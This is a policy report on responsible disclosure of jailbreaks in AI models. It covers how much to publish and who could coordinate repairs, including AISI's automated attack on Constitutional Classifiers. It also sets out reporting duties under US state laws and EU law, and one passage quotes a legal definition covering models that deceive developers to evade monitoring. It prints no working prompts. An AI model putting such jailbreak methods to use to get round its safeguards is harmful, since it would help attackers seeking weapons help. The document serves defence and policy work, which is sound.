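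Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can use AI models to fix weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. People like this may not have the skill or patience to develop a jailbreak, but they could copy a published prompt.

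Publication is also irreversible, which is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is large and the facts are uncertain. Someone who withholds a prompt can still release it later.

Waiting also has risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's earlier argument that some researchers may sell jailbreaks on a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. Others may publish everything to get attention, to force a repair or to retaliate against a company that treated them badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see a warning in the recent case of an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six flaws in Microsoft products. A developer that wants researchers to keep a prompt secret should therefore offer them a date, credit and a decision on their report.

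Supporters of publishing and supporters of withholding can agree on much, because most arguments for publishing concern whether a jailbreak exists and how severe it is, while most arguments for withholding concern the method and the prompt. A public statement that a named model had a severe, unrepaired jailbreak for 60 days would put almost as much pressure on the developer as publishing the prompt would, and would help attackers far less.

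### Publishing the finding, the method or the prompt

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it published the finding that the model could be jailbroken, but not the jailbreaks themselves. The model's system card, quoted in *Policy Pulse*, disclosed that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks that also worked in long tasks, and that these "were often developed within hours". A bank can use this information to decide how far to trust the model. Attackers also learn that a search is likely to succeed and roughly how much expert time it took, but they still have to find a jailbreak themselves.

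The LessWrong researcher went slightly further, publishing a table of results for each model but withholding the prompt template. Defenders can see from such a table which companies have the problem, but attackers can also see which model to try first. That is a reason to warn the worst-affected developers before publishing it.

In February 2026, AISI released information about Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated method for building jailbreaks, as part of its responsible disclosure process. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The description lets other developers test for the weakness and researchers build on the work. An attacker who can only copy and paste would gain little from it, but a capable criminal group could try to rebuild the system. Publishing was probably the right choice, because the weakness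 affected more than one company's defences and anybody designing a similar classifier needed to know about it.

Some organisations publish a summary of a jailbreak and sell the most dangerous part, the full prompts. 0DIN, the security group behind the JEF scoring scale, does this with jailbreaks that affect multiple models. Customers of its threat feed get the prompts, which security teams can use to test their own products. But the free summary already describes the tactic in some detail, so the paywall protects only the exact wording. The arrangement also depends on how carefully 0DIN checks its customers, and it leaves out developers who cannot pay.

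Publishing a jailbreak prompt is rarely justified while the technique still works on a capable model. Researchers sometimes need prompts to check each other's results, but they can get them privately on request. Publishing an old prompt that every current model blocks is less of a problem, although someone should first test whether small changes make it work again.

A researcher who means to publish only the finding can easily reveal part of the technique too. A screenshot may show some of the prompt, and a name for the technique may describe how it works. The researcher can check for this by asking someone who doesn't know the jailbreak to try to reconstruct it from a draft of the announcement.

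How much detail to publish also depends on the subject. For most cyber jailbreaks, it seems reasonable to publish a general description of the method after the repair, since defenders can use it and the affected software can be patched. For a jailbreak that gives detailed help with biological weapons, the public version should probably include only that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how far the repair has progressed.

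### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026, Pliny announced that he was withholding a jailbreak that he claimed worked on models from several companies. No developer or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed the claim, and there seems to be no public account of a resulting repair.

Pliny's record makes the claim plausible but does not prove it. According to Infobae, he has found weaknesses in ChatGPT, Grok and earlier Claude models, has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together. But Anthropic disputed his June 2026 claim about Fable 5, saying that the examples he posted did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. That dispute was partly about what counts as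 a jailbreak, and a claim about several companies' models raises the same question for each company.

Withholding the prompt was responsible if the claim is true, but it also made the claim almost impossible for outsiders to check. A researcher who has found nothing could make the same announcement. To be more convincing without releasing the prompt, a researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text. If the researcher later publishes the prompt, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the prompt existed when the hash was published. The hash doesn't show whether the prompt works, so the researcher should also let an independent tester run it on each model and publish the success rates.

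### Who could coordinate disclosure

A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models currently has to find five contacts and negotiate five timetables. Several organisations could take over some of that work.

**The Frontier Model Forum** has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This should be the fastest route between members, because they have already agreed on terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to routinely share jailbreak data and repairs through it, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data, and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has led to any repairs. SpaceXAI is not among the six members the Forum lists, so it would not automatically receive a warning through the agreement, although FAR.AI found its Grok 4.5 the easiest to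 break of the four models it tested. An outside researcher also needs a member to pass the report on.

**CERT/CC**, the coordination centre of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this job for ordinary software since 1988. It accepts reports, helps the affected companies arrange repairs, manages embargoes and publishes advisories. In July 2026, academics at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. This lets researchers use an institution that software companies already know, but AI Frontiers describes the project as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. CERT/CC would also need outside specialists to judge a biological jailbreak, since its experience is in software.

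Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a dedicated clearinghouse in the medium term. It would take reports year-round, verify submitters' identities, and grade each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Developers could also use it to share training data for classifiers. After the embargo, researchers could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded bounty, and the clearinghouse would publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, their severity, and the time taken to repair them.

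The published repair times would probably do the most good, because customers could compare how quickly companies fix jailbreaks, which they now have to take on trust. But the clearinghouse's store of working jailbreaks for every major model would attract spies and criminals, so it should keep as few prompts as possible and delete them when it no longer needs them. If the developers pay for the clearinghouse, they may also press it to grade leniently. Fixed contributions over several years would reduce that pressure, because no company could cut its payment after an embarrassing grade.

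CNAS proposes a standing US government process. Besides grading jailbreaks, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would share information across the government, decide when to authorise public disclosure, and meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. These meetings would make officials less likely to treat an ordinary jailbreak as an emergency.

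The power to authorise disclosure is the weakest part of the proposal. CNAS does not explain what would happen to a researcher who published without permission, or how long the agencies could take to decide. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so some researchers may suspect that it would rather use a jailbreak than have it repaired. Researchers outside the United States have even less reason to ask for its approval. An agency that recommended a publication date, and had to give reasons for any delay, would probably receive more reports.

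The US government is also setting up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which is easy to confuse with these proposals. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. It is meant to coordinate how operators of critical infrastructure find, confirm and repair software vulnerabilities, so it deals mainly with flaws that AI tools discover, not jailbreaks of the tools themselves. Anthropic has promised to take part. In an article quoted in *Policy Pulse*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne warned that the new body might hold meetings and collect information, then stall at the harder work of getting flaws repaired. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could fail in the same way.

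### When US state law requires a report

None of the three US state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to report a jailbreak merely because someone found it. They require reports of a "critical safety incident", and all three define the term in nearly the same words. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
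- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak would most likely come under the second part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

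Three hypothetical cases show the gaps in this requirement. If a researcher finds a universal biological jailbreak and nobody uses it, the developer does not have to report it. If someone uses the jailbreak to make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people, the developer must report the incident. If a criminal gang directs a jailbroken model step by step through a cyberattack that causes $2 billion of damage, the developer might not have to report it, because humans were overseeing the model throughout.

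The laws are stricter than the industry's severity scales in one respect. They exclude harm from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model these companies build. A developer could not claim this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

| Law | In effect | Deadline for a critical safety incident | Who receives the report |
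|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2027 or 2028 (sources differ) | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not create a separate duty to report dangerous jailbreaks. The laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they would not cover a company that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

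Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

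Sources disagree on when the Illinois law takes effect, so the date needs checking. *Policy Pulse* reports that the law, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2028, while Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* gives 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, may explain the difference. It delays the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor until 2028, but not the duty to report incidents. A cautious developer would prepare to report from January 2027. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, published after the signing, confirms the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

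The public will see little of what developers report. California exempts the reports from public records requests, though officials may pass them to legislators, the governor and federal agencies. Even those copies may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, California will publish an annual summary without company names, so customers cannot use it to compare developers.

SB 53 could still affect how a developer handles a jailbreak that it need not report. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knew of an unrepaired universal jailbreak for biological weapons would take a legal risk if it told customers that its safeguards reliably prevented help with such weapons. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks or face penalties of up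 to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to notify the government of severe jailbreaks, California can enforce that promise, even though the law itself does not require such notice.

Employees who assess or manage these risks also have some protection. A developer may not stop them from telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the company has no duty to report such a danger, and that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. The outsiders most likely to find a jailbreak therefore have less legal protection than these employees if they report it to the state.

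### When EU law requires a report

The EU's AI Act also ties reporting to harm, but sets a much lower threshold. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones, have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A jailbreak that nobody has used would not normally qualify, but one that contributed to a death could.

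The voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the first report, from 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers should check the current text for later changes.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has set separate deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for reports about vulnerabilities and incidents. The act concerns the security of hardware and software products, so a jailbreak of a hosted model probably would not count as a vulnerability under it. A flaw that let an attacker take over an AI coding tool on someone's computer would be much more likely to count.
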